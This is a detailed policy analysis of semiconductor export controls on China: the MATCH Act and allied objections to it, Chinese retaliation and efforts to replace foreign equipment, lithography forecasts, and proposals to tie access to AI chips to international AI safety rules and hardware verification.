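The MATCH Act would cover all immersion DUV machines regardless of overlay, the accuracy measure the Dutch used to limit their own list. The Netherlands already requires licences for nearly all of these machines, but it decides each application itself. Under the bill, it would have to refuse sales to any factory in China, except existing ones that foreign companies own and run, such as those of Samsung and SK hynix. As with EUV machines, a Chinese buyer could not get around the ban by setting up a new company.

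The same treatment would apply to certain deposition and etching tools, and to other equipment that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill aims to withhold chokepoint machines without restricting those that China can already replace. It is much stricter towards factories that make advanced chips and towards certain companies, including SMIC, Huawei and Chinese toolmakers. These factories and companies would lose access to almost any item that contains American technology.

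The House text also covers servicing, which it defines broadly to include remote advice, software updates and training. The allies would have to refuse all of these services to the listed factories. According to ChinaTalk, this part of the bill could have the greatest effect.

Negotiators have since softened the proposal, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so. How much this helps ASML depends on how often Washington grants permission. It doesn't help the Dutch government, which would still lose the decision to Washington.

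The United States would control machines made abroad through the foreign direct product rule or its control over American components. The House text covers any machine with any American content. It also covers any machine that contains a chip, on the presumption that American technology helped make the chip. Modern chipmaking tools contain many chips, so the text would cover nearly all of them.

In the game, a penalty makes selling less attractive. The MATCH Act would go further and take the choice away from an ally that refused to restrict sales. Its company would lose the Chinese sales anyway, and its government would lose control over the licences. An ally that adopted matching rules could recover that control, but the United States would have to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened those rules. The Act would also reassure allies about each other.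 Japan, for example, need not fear that ASML would profit if the Dutch refused to restrict sales, because Washington would restrict ASML as well.

ChinaTalk described the resulting controls as almost immutable because no president could repeal them alone. That seems too strong for the original House text, which would expire after five years. Chinese manufacturers might be able to wait out the controls if they had stockpiled enough parts.

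### The allies' objections

Dutch ministers' main objection is that an American law would govern Dutch exports. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He called the restrictions far too broad and said they could stop ASML from doing business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

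Sjoerdsma had already lobbied in Washington in June, on the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, as Reuters reported in *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Jetten argues that existing agreements are enough to address American concerns.

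The Dutch parliament also wrote to American lawmakers, warning that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Other Europeans have backed the Dutch. At a press conference with Jetten, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, though he did not name the United States. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) ("Dutch PM criticises US plan for new restrictions"), the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls rather than have them imposed. In these remarks, neither man rejected restrictions on China as such. The Netherlands restricted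 EUV machines before the United States restricted much chipmaking equipment, so its defence of sovereignty is more than an excuse for selling.

Lost revenue also affects whether allies keep restricting sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML could bear that loss, since it made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter alone, and strong demand from other countries might replace some of the orders. But the United States is asking the Dutch company to give up far more than most allied companies would have to.

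If ASML is right that a ban would speed up its Chinese competitors, restricting sales is a worse choice than it appears in the game. The 7 points of security would shrink as Chinese machines improved, and the lost sales might never return. ChinaTalk finds this argument weak overall, though less so for etching and deposition tools, which Chinese firms can already make. Those firms have no good substitute for ASML's machines, so a ban would hurt most in lithography.

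Japan faces the same deadline, and Tokyo Electron would lose some of the same freedom as ASML. The Japanese government has its own reasons to preserve the trade and its control over export decisions. It insisted in 2023 that it was not following the United States, and it still reviews sales to China case by case, whereas the MATCH Act would require it to refuse them. But Japan has no bloc like the EU to back it in a dispute with Washington, and it relies on American forces for its defence. It is therefore more likely to negotiate matching controls than to defy Washington openly, especially if the Dutch have to accept the same terms.

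### The December defence bill

The MATCH Act's supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July they were trying to include three China measures in the bill, and Beijing denounced those measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to all three on 3 December. According to Faisal, he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

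The other two measures concern finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, as Faisal describes it, would have the Commerce Department write rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by locating them or by checking inventories.

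Washington has been asking ASML to give up sales in China while allowing Nvidia to sell H200s there case by case. Nvidia had stopped those sales by December, but it still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. A law that also limited American chip sales would make the request to allies a little fairer and weaken the complaint that they pay for a policy that exempts American firms.

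On 4 December the negotiators had yet to publish the final text, and the Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in the middle of the month. In Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) ("Jetten, with Macron, attacks US plan to restrict ASML's exports"), ANP gave the MATCH Act almost no chance of failing while it remained tied to the defence bill. That condition matters because in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten was still fighting the act and announced a direct appeal to Congress.

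### Can Washington make it work?

American law can leave ASML no sensible choice but to obey Washington, even though it cannot oblige the Dutch parliament to change Dutch law. ASML's machines contain parts that only American companies make, and the company builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. ChinaTalk notes that the United States could in theory cut off a disobedient company from American technology, fine it or seize its assets.

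Cutting ASML off from all American components would damage every advanced chipmaker, including American ones. Under the House text, Washington could make a narrower threat, letting ASML keep buying the components but forbidding it to use them in machines for China. This threat is more credible because machines for other customers would be unaffected.

Past US attempts to control European companies' trade had mixed results. According to ChinaTalk, President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries in 1982 to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

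When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU used a 1996 law known as the blocking statute to forbid European companies to comply. The French oil company Total and many other large firms left Iran anyway, because staying would have risked their access to American banks and customers.

ASML's position looks more like Total's, since it depends on American suppliers and customers much more than on Chinese ones. ChinaTalk adds that Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas a ban on equipment sales mostly threatens particular companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also negotiated with Washington for years, and already tolerate some American control over their machines when buyers try to divert them through other countries.

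ChinaTalk expected in June that the quarrel would be minor compared with others, such as those over American threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO. A prime minister, a national parliament and an EU commissioner have since joined the protests, which suggests the political damage was greater than it looked in June. But a government that protests can still prefer to administer the restriction itself once the law has passed.

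The greater harm from compelling allies may be weaker enforcement. American officials can't inspect Dutch factories or search Japanese company records at will. They depend on the allied countries' customs officers, intelligence services and licensing offices, and the Toshiba case showed that an ally's ministry can fail to find a breach even after a tip. An ally that restricts sales only because Washington forced it to has less reason to look hard for breaches, and could interpret the rules narrowly. The US administration might also interpret them narrowly, and ChinaTalk says it would probably do no more than the minimum to enforce the act.

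A limit on frontier AI would require more of allies than a ban on sales to China does. They would have to agree on which buyers comply with the AI rules, share what they know about data centres and cut off customers that break their promises. Washington can more easily compel a company to withhold a machine than compel a government to make those judgements in good faith.

### Who has to belong

The number of governments needed depends on which products they want to restrict. The Netherlands alone can stop sales of EUV lithography machines, but controlling finished AI processors, their memory, and the equipment to make them would require six governments.

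| Government | Main contribution | If it alone stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Processor designs, design software, etching, deposition and inspection tools | Buyers could get the leading processors and many of the tools to copy them |
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion DUV machines, and their servicing | Chinese factories could expand advanced production |
| Japan | Immersion DUV machines, etching and deposition tools, photoresist | Japanese toolmakers could replace many American and Dutch sales |
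| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging of processors | Excluded developers could order their own designs from TSMC |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Chinese processors would no longer be short of memory |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for lithography machines | Chinese toolmakers could buy the parts they find hardest to make |

American law could prevent some of these outcomes without the allied government's consent, because TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix all use American technology. The table describes what each country's cooperation adds.

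Taiwan would have to keep excluded buyers from ordering chips under another name. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one in a Huawei processor. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export blacklist in June 2025, so it has already accepted part of this role. It follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list but is not a member, so a new club would give it a formal say.

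South Korea would mainly need to withhold high-bandwidth memory, including memory already attached to processors, and the specialised machines that stack it. It would also have to stop its toolmakers from taking over sales that American and Japanese firms lose. Samsung and SK hynix have large memory factories in China that need foreign tools and servicing, which exposes the country to retaliation and to badly drafted controls. The MATCH Act's exception for existing foreign-owned factories removes some of that risk. South Korea is still not among the 33 countries exempt from the American equipment rule of December 2024, and adding it would be an obvious offer for Washington to make.

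Germany has less to give up because Carl Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML rather than Chinese chip factories. Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines, and Trumpf makes the laser that produces their light. Germany would mainly have to keep these parts, and the knowledge behind them, away from Chinese toolmakers. Its position within the EU may matter as much, because the EU would struggle to respond strongly to American pressure over ASML without German support.

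These countries already meet in a wider American-led group. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its declaration at the start. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the launch without signing, and Germany did not sign either.

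Under the declaration, members agree to look for joint investments, reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, and build trusted technology networks, including data centres and AI models. They also agree to protect sensitive technologies from undue access or control by countries of concern. The declaration is not legally binding and contains no common list of restricted goods, no deadline, no limit on AI training, and no penalty for a member that sells what another has withheld.

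Pax Silica could still make a stricter club easier to form, because members that receive investment and secure supplies have something to lose by leaving. But it has not settled the argument over export controls. The Netherlands joined the pact in June 2026, the same month Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act.

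## How has China retaliated and replaced foreign equipment?

China has responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of minerals and parts that foreign factories need, which can stop a production line within weeks. It has also spent heavily on making its own chipmaking equipment, which takes years. The retaliation affects whether allies stay in a supplier club, which has leverage only until China can replace the equipment they withhold.

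### Gallium, germanium and graphite

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its first controls on immersion machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Gallium is used in radar, LEDs and power chips, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and more than half of its germanium. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, while exporters waited for licences. Shipments resumed within months, at higher prices, and no major chip factory had to close. The Japanese and Dutch controls took effect on schedule.

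China also announced export controls on graphite on 20 October 2023, three days after the United States revised its chip rules. Battery makers use graphite for anodes, and China refined nearly all of the supply. South Korean battery companies were the most worried, but China began approving export licences for them before the end of the year. The United States kept its chip rules.

In December 2024, a day after new American export controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, China went beyond licensing and banned most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Some shipments evaded this ban too. Reuters reported in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico.

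### Rare earths

The rare-earth controls did much more damage. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in strong magnets. Within two months Ford had closed a Chicago car plant for a week and Suzuki had paused production of its Swift.

Washington made concessions on chips. In early July it lifted the restrictions it had imposed in May on chip-design software. Later that month it let Nvidia resume H20 sales, a decision Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the deal on magnets.

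On 9 October 2025 China announced that it would extend its controls to five more rare earths and, for the first time, to foreign-made products containing Chinese material, much like the American foreign direct product rule. It would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips case by case. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, China suspended the package for a year, before its main parts had taken effect. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended for a year a new rule extending its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by listed ones.

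China's suspension of new rare-earth controls was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, Beijing extended it only to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The April 2025 licensing system still applies, as the suspension never covered it. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) links the short extension to talks on a broader trade deal.

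Beijing also extended its separate suspension of the 2024 mineral ban, moving the expiry date from 28 November to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a ban on sales to American military users remains in force, and cites a researcher at a Chinese state institute who called the extension a sign of goodwill. The extension also lets Beijing respond quickly if the MATCH Act becomes law in December, since both suspensions expire within weeks of the expected vote.

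The published American concessions covered software, the H20, tariffs and the blacklist, but not lithography machines. Retaliation could still break up a club of suppliers. In the previous section's two-supplier game, each government scored 2 if both restricted sales, so retaliation that lowered each score by more than 2 would leave both governments worse off than if they had sold freely.

### Nexperia and Japan

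China can also withhold cheap components. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips used throughout cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over the company's major decisions, saying it feared that technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech.

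On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. By the end of October, Honda had stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began granting exemptions in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, less than seven weeks after China's block. The government kept its limits on ASML's exports, and the court's measures stayed in place.

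Nexperia remains divided. It is suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they built a separate supply chain in China, which Wingtech denies (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). In November 2026 the Dutch court imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. By then, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*). Nexperia's court-appointed officials are looking for investors and deny Wingtech's claim that they proposed splitting off the Chinese business (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

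China has threatened Japan over chip equipment more than it has cut off supplies. In 2024 Chinese officials warned Tokyo of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted equipment sales and servicing, according to Bloomberg, and Toyota worried about losing access to minerals. Japan widened its controls anyway in May 2025. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and opened an anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese chipmaking gas, but these measures stemmed from a dispute over Taiwan.

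China had also withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by building stockpiles and financing Lynas, an Australian producer. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. Withholding supply helped create a competitor, but a decade and a half later China still refines over 90% of the world's rare earths.

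### Which foreign tools China can replace

Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025 and should reach 39% by 2030, according to Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*. The China Semiconductor Industry Association puts the 2025 share at 35%, up ten percentage points in a year (van Gerven 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). That exceeds an official target of 30%, but it is probably at the high end, because Yole's figure is closer to the 21% that Caixin Global reported for the second quarter of 2025.

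Government pressure explains part of the rise. Chipmakers that add capacity must reportedly buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers, and Beijing wants 70% for older manufacturing processes by 2027, according to TrendForce (2026).

Chinese firms' progress varies widely by tool. They have advanced furthest in polishing machines, which flatten the wafer between layers, thanks mainly to Hwatsing. In etching and deposition, their share of the home market passed 40% in 2025, by the association's count. Naura, AMEC and Piotech lead in these tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's share of the deposition market rose from 2% to 7% between 2019 and 2024.

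AMEC, which specialises in etching, had more than 8,800 process chambers (the sealed units where machines treat wafers) on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). One of its tools for 5 nm chips has entered testing at TSMC, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

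The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Tokyo Electron has a lot to lose from this trend, since it earned more than 40% of its revenue from Chinese customers in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

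Chinese firms remain weak in inspection tools, in the machines that coat and develop photoresist, and in ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. They are weakest in lithography, where Yole Group puts their share below 5%, most of it in machines for packaging finished chips. SMEE, the oldest Chinese lithography company, has sold packaging machines but has never sold its 90 nm chipmaking model commercially.

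### Immersion DUV machines

In July 2026 Reuters identified Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the state-owned company producing China's first domestic immersion DUV machines. Aishengna was founded in 2023 and has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a firm affiliated with a Huawei-backed toolmaker. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). By the end of July it had delivered the first five, which went into testing at chip factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

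ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025. Before a factory can rely on a machine, it must not only print a pattern but also align each layer precisely, process many wafers an hour and keep working for months. Reuters' source said Aishengna's machine needs more testing and remains far from ASML's standard. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited output, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

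That article presents the deliveries as embarrassing for AI Futures Project, whose *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* had predicted a month earlier that large-scale Chinese use of immersion DUV would come in the mid-2030s. But the forecast was about machines that make 7 nm chips in commercial volume, and Aishengna's machines are designed for 28 nm chips.

AI Futures reached its dates by comparing China's progress with ASML's. It judged that a Chinese prototype in 2025 resembled ASML's machines from 2007. ASML had its first 7 nm-capable model in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018. The same intervals give 2033 to 2036 for China. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038.

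The forecast already assumed that China might have a machine comparable to ASML's 2009 model in 2027. If Aishengna's first deliveries match that model, China is a year ahead of the forecast, and the first range moves to 2032 to 2035. If they are worse, the range may not change.

### EUV machines

China's most advanced known EUV project finished a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly a whole factory floor. By the end of that year, the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to a Reuters investigation that TrendForce summarises. The builders used parts salvaged from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates worked on taking components apart and copying them. People in the project said they could hardly have built it without former ASML employees.

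In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it says has 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for volume production needed about 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour. If speed rose in proportion to power, 15 watts would allow seven or eight wafers an hour. A complete machine also needs mirrors, a vacuum system and stages to hold the wafer and mask.

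Forecasts differ partly because forecasters mean different things by success:

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, per NewKerala | Not given | 2028 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | Not given | China 10 to 15 years behind |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures, June 2026 | 2032 to 2038, for 7 nm chips in commercial volume | 2037 to 2044, for 5 nm chips in commercial volume |
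| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |

People close to China's EUV project told Reuters that 2030 was a more realistic date than 2028 for working chips. Even 2030 could fit the AI Futures forecast, because ASML took 13 years to get from machines that could be called pre-commercial, in 2006, to commercial production in 2019. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

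The AI Futures dates are based on the history of one company, ASML, and China may not repeat it. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, can study its machines and have far more government money. AI may also speed up their software and simulations. The forecast lists this as a large uncertainty and leaves it out of its base dates. But China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's partners did. ASML could draw on Zeiss and Trumpf, which already led the world in optics and lasers, and on years of testing with TSMC.

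### Does restriction create the competitor?

Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre told Reuters that American controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography" (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). Her argument concerns chipmakers' willingness to use domestic machines. A new machine improves when a factory runs thousands of wafers through it and its makers fix what fails, but a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to accept the lost output. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate" a domestic lithography machine in its factory. The controls made even factories that could still buy abroad more willing to use domestic machines, because they feared further controls.

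The usual reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before October 2022. The government backed SMEE's founding in 2002 to make DUV machines, and a second lithography programme followed in 2008, then a roadmap in 2015. 박 (2026) recalls in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* ("Seven years into China's chip 'new Long March', DUV self-reliance begins") that Xi called for a "new Long March" in May 2019.

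Not all of this history supports the reply. Xi spoke just after Washington moved against Huawei, and Huawei turned to domestic equipment after losing access to TSMC in 2020, so both were reacting to earlier restrictions. The programmes of 2002 and 2008 predated these restrictions but failed to produce a commercially successful DUV machine. That suggests government money was not enough while chipmakers could buy better machines.

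But China built world-leading battery and display industries without a foreign embargo to push it. Continued sales can also help a competitor, because Chinese engineers take imported machines apart to learn from them. A government deciding whether to restrict sales has to compare what Chinese toolmakers gain when local chipmakers can't buy foreign equipment with what they lose in machines, parts and training.

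Better data could help separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy. If the controls were the main cause, chipmakers should have switched to domestic equipment fastest in the tools and factories the controls covered, and soon after each new rule. If policy was the main cause, factories making older chips, which could still buy most foreign equipment, should have switched at a similar pace, with jumps after new subsidies or purchase quotas. The increase Yole reports, from 8% to 23.2%, covers a period that includes both the controls and the quotas, so it doesn't show which was the main cause.

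Even a detailed comparison of restricted and unrestricted factories would be flawed, because unrestricted factories may also switch to domestic equipment for fear of being restricted next. The clearest test would be a lasting relaxation of the controls. If Chinese buyers then returned to foreign suppliers, that would show the controls had been driving them away. If they stayed with domestic suppliers, the reason could be either Chinese policy or lost trust in foreign suppliers.

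Export controls have probably sped up the development of Chinese etching and deposition tools, which were already close to good enough. In lithography, the controls have given Chinese toolmakers willing customers, but those toolmakers do not yet have a machine that can replace ASML's.

### How long each chokepoint may last

Etching, deposition and polishing tools are already weak chokepoints for older chips. The allies can still slow China's production of advanced chips by withholding these tools, because Chinese suppliers can't yet equip every new line. This advantage could largely disappear by about 2030 if those suppliers' market share grows as Yole expects. Inspection tools should remain a chokepoint for longer, though there is no forecast of how long.

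UBS's estimate suggests that China would have its own immersion DUV machines in volume sometime between 2028 and 2031. It may not be able to mass-produce 7 nm chips with them until 2032 or later. This timing matters most for how many AI chips China can make, since SMIC already makes them without EUV. Servicing should remain a source of pressure even after Chinese machines go on sale, because Aishengna plans to make only 25 machines through 2027, while China has stockpiled 300 or more foreign DUV scanners.

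EUV will probably remain a chokepoint into the second half of the 2030s. A breakthrough in AI-assisted engineering could end that sooner, but a prototype that prints a few chips in 2028 or 2030 would not.

Allied control of high-bandwidth memory looks less durable. According to 박, the Korean industry doubts that CXMT can easily mass-produce HBM3 or HBM3E within two to three years. That puts Chinese supply of these older generations around 2029 at the earliest, by which time Nvidia will have moved well past them.

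Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography machines, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Even a fully Chinese machine could not print chips without it, and factories cannot stockpile it for long because it keeps for only months. Most of the supply comes from Japan, which still buys most of its rare earths from China.

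## How could access to chips be made conditional on AI safety rules?

The 2023 understanding gave China no reason to make its AI development safer. Conditional access would offer chips in return for following agreed AI rules. Researchers have worked out two such schemes in some detail. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that partly took this approach, but dropped it four months later.

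### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge set out one scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It starts with national law. A developer would have to notify its government before any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold taken from a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Over time the developer would also have to submit a risk assessment, protect the model's weights from theft, and let outsiders test the model before release. Regulators could eventually refuse permission for a run.

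An international AI agency would then set common standards for these national rules and check that governments enforce them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy. The AI agency would likewise inspect member countries and help them with research and computing.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make chips would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that changed its rules later could regain access.

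Belfield took this idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets members supply nuclear material or processing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection. At first, a buyer could import inspected fuel while running other reactors that nobody inspected. The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed this gap in 1992 by requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. A chip agreement that covered only imported processors could have a similar gap, because a country could use those for approved work and carry out a forbidden training run on older or domestic chips. Belfield's version avoids this in theory, because the agency would judge the country's whole system of regulation.

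He expects the agreement to grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

1. Manufacturers give every advanced AI chip a unique identity, and sellers report each transfer to a shared registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one.
2. Each owner answers for a chip until it records a sale to the next owner. Auditors visit suppliers and data centres at random to confirm that the chips are where the registry lists them.
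3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as location checks or a licence that a chip needs in order to keep running.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

Registries, audits and on-chip features would help the United States enforce its current restrictions on China, so governments have a reason to build them even if they never agree on AI rules. But that also means they might stop there, with stricter restrictions and no offer of chips to countries that follow AI rules. Belfield thinks the process could take years or decades and that the agency would probably begin without China.

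### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar body that would certify governments and leave them to inspect their own companies. Its main model is aviation, where the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country oversees them badly. Belfield's agency would be more willing to inspect data centres itself, though he calls the difference a matter of degree.

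Keeping foreign inspectors out of AI companies would reassure governments that fear espionage. It would also make cheating easier, because a government that wanted to protect a company would control most of the evidence about it. Small states often have no AI regulator, so the international body could inspect companies for them. This would cost them less and be more convincing to other states.

Participating countries would make certification a condition for exporting chips and other AI inputs. They would also adopt a "no undercut" rule to stop a buyer refused by one country from buying from another. Some existing export control groups have such a rule, but the Wassenaar Arrangement does not.

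Trager and colleagues would go further and make the export restrictions a condition of certification. A member that sold chips to an uncertified country would lose its own certificate and therefore its own chip supply. In the two-supplier game, this is a penalty for selling. The penalty would be severe for the Netherlands and Japan, which import most of the AI processors they use, and milder for the United States, whose companies design them. The same link makes the arrangement fragile, and Trager and colleagues warn that if one important market left, a series of others could follow. They still think a small group could begin, and GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests starting with a few major players.

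### An order for 100,000 processors

This example combines parts of both schemes. A country with no advanced chip industry wants to buy 100,000 processors, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100, for a new data centre. The processors would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about a month, so the country needs certification before anyone may fill the order.

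| Stage | What the country or buyer must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | A law on large training runs, and a regulator able to stop one | The international agency |
| Sale | The buyer's real owners, the site, and protection against theft | The exporting government and the seller |
| Delivery | Every processor at the declared site | Inspectors, using the registry |
| Operation | Who uses the processors, for how long, and with what permission | The national regulator, whose work the agency audits |

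The company running the data centre would do most of the daily work. In Trager and colleagues' version, any centre with more than about 1,000 such chips needs a licence. Its operator must account for every chip it buys, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who are training frontier models.

The number of processors inspectors must check depends on how few a cheat would need. A secret run of 10²⁶ calculations spread over a year would take about 8,000 processors, or 8% of the order. If 8% were missing and inspectors looked for n processors chosen at random from the registry, their chance of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which reaches 99% when they check 56. This supports Belfield's view that random audits would probably be enough, so long as the owner cannot pass off cheap chips as the missing ones. If the processors were four times as fast, a cheat would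 need only 2% of the order, and inspectors would have to check about 230 for the same chance.

The owner could also keep every processor in place and hide the run among ordinary work. Inspectors would then need a convincing explanation for more than 92% of the processors' working hours over the year, which is much harder to get than a count of the processors.

If a developer exceeds the threshold without permission and the country's regulator stops the run, punishes the developer and informs the agency, the country should keep its certificate, because its system worked. If the government ignored the run or ordered it, the agency would withdraw the certificate. Members would then stop deliveries, and their cloud companies would cut off the developer.

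The 100,000 processors would still be in the country. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. That is true for a developer trying to keep up with the leaders, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability. The processors could still perform 10²⁶ calculations in a month, and better training methods would let them produce a more capable model each year. Suppliers could reduce this risk by delivering in batches. With only the first 20,000 processors, the same run would take almost five months, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

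### What inspectors can verify today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. The table gives the ratings for the methods that matter most to a supplier club.

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Usable now | Misses privately owned computers |
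| Registry of chips | Near-term | Loses track of smuggled chips |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term, in software | Someone could fake a chip's replies |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Remote licences and off-switches | Needs research and development | Many governments would object |
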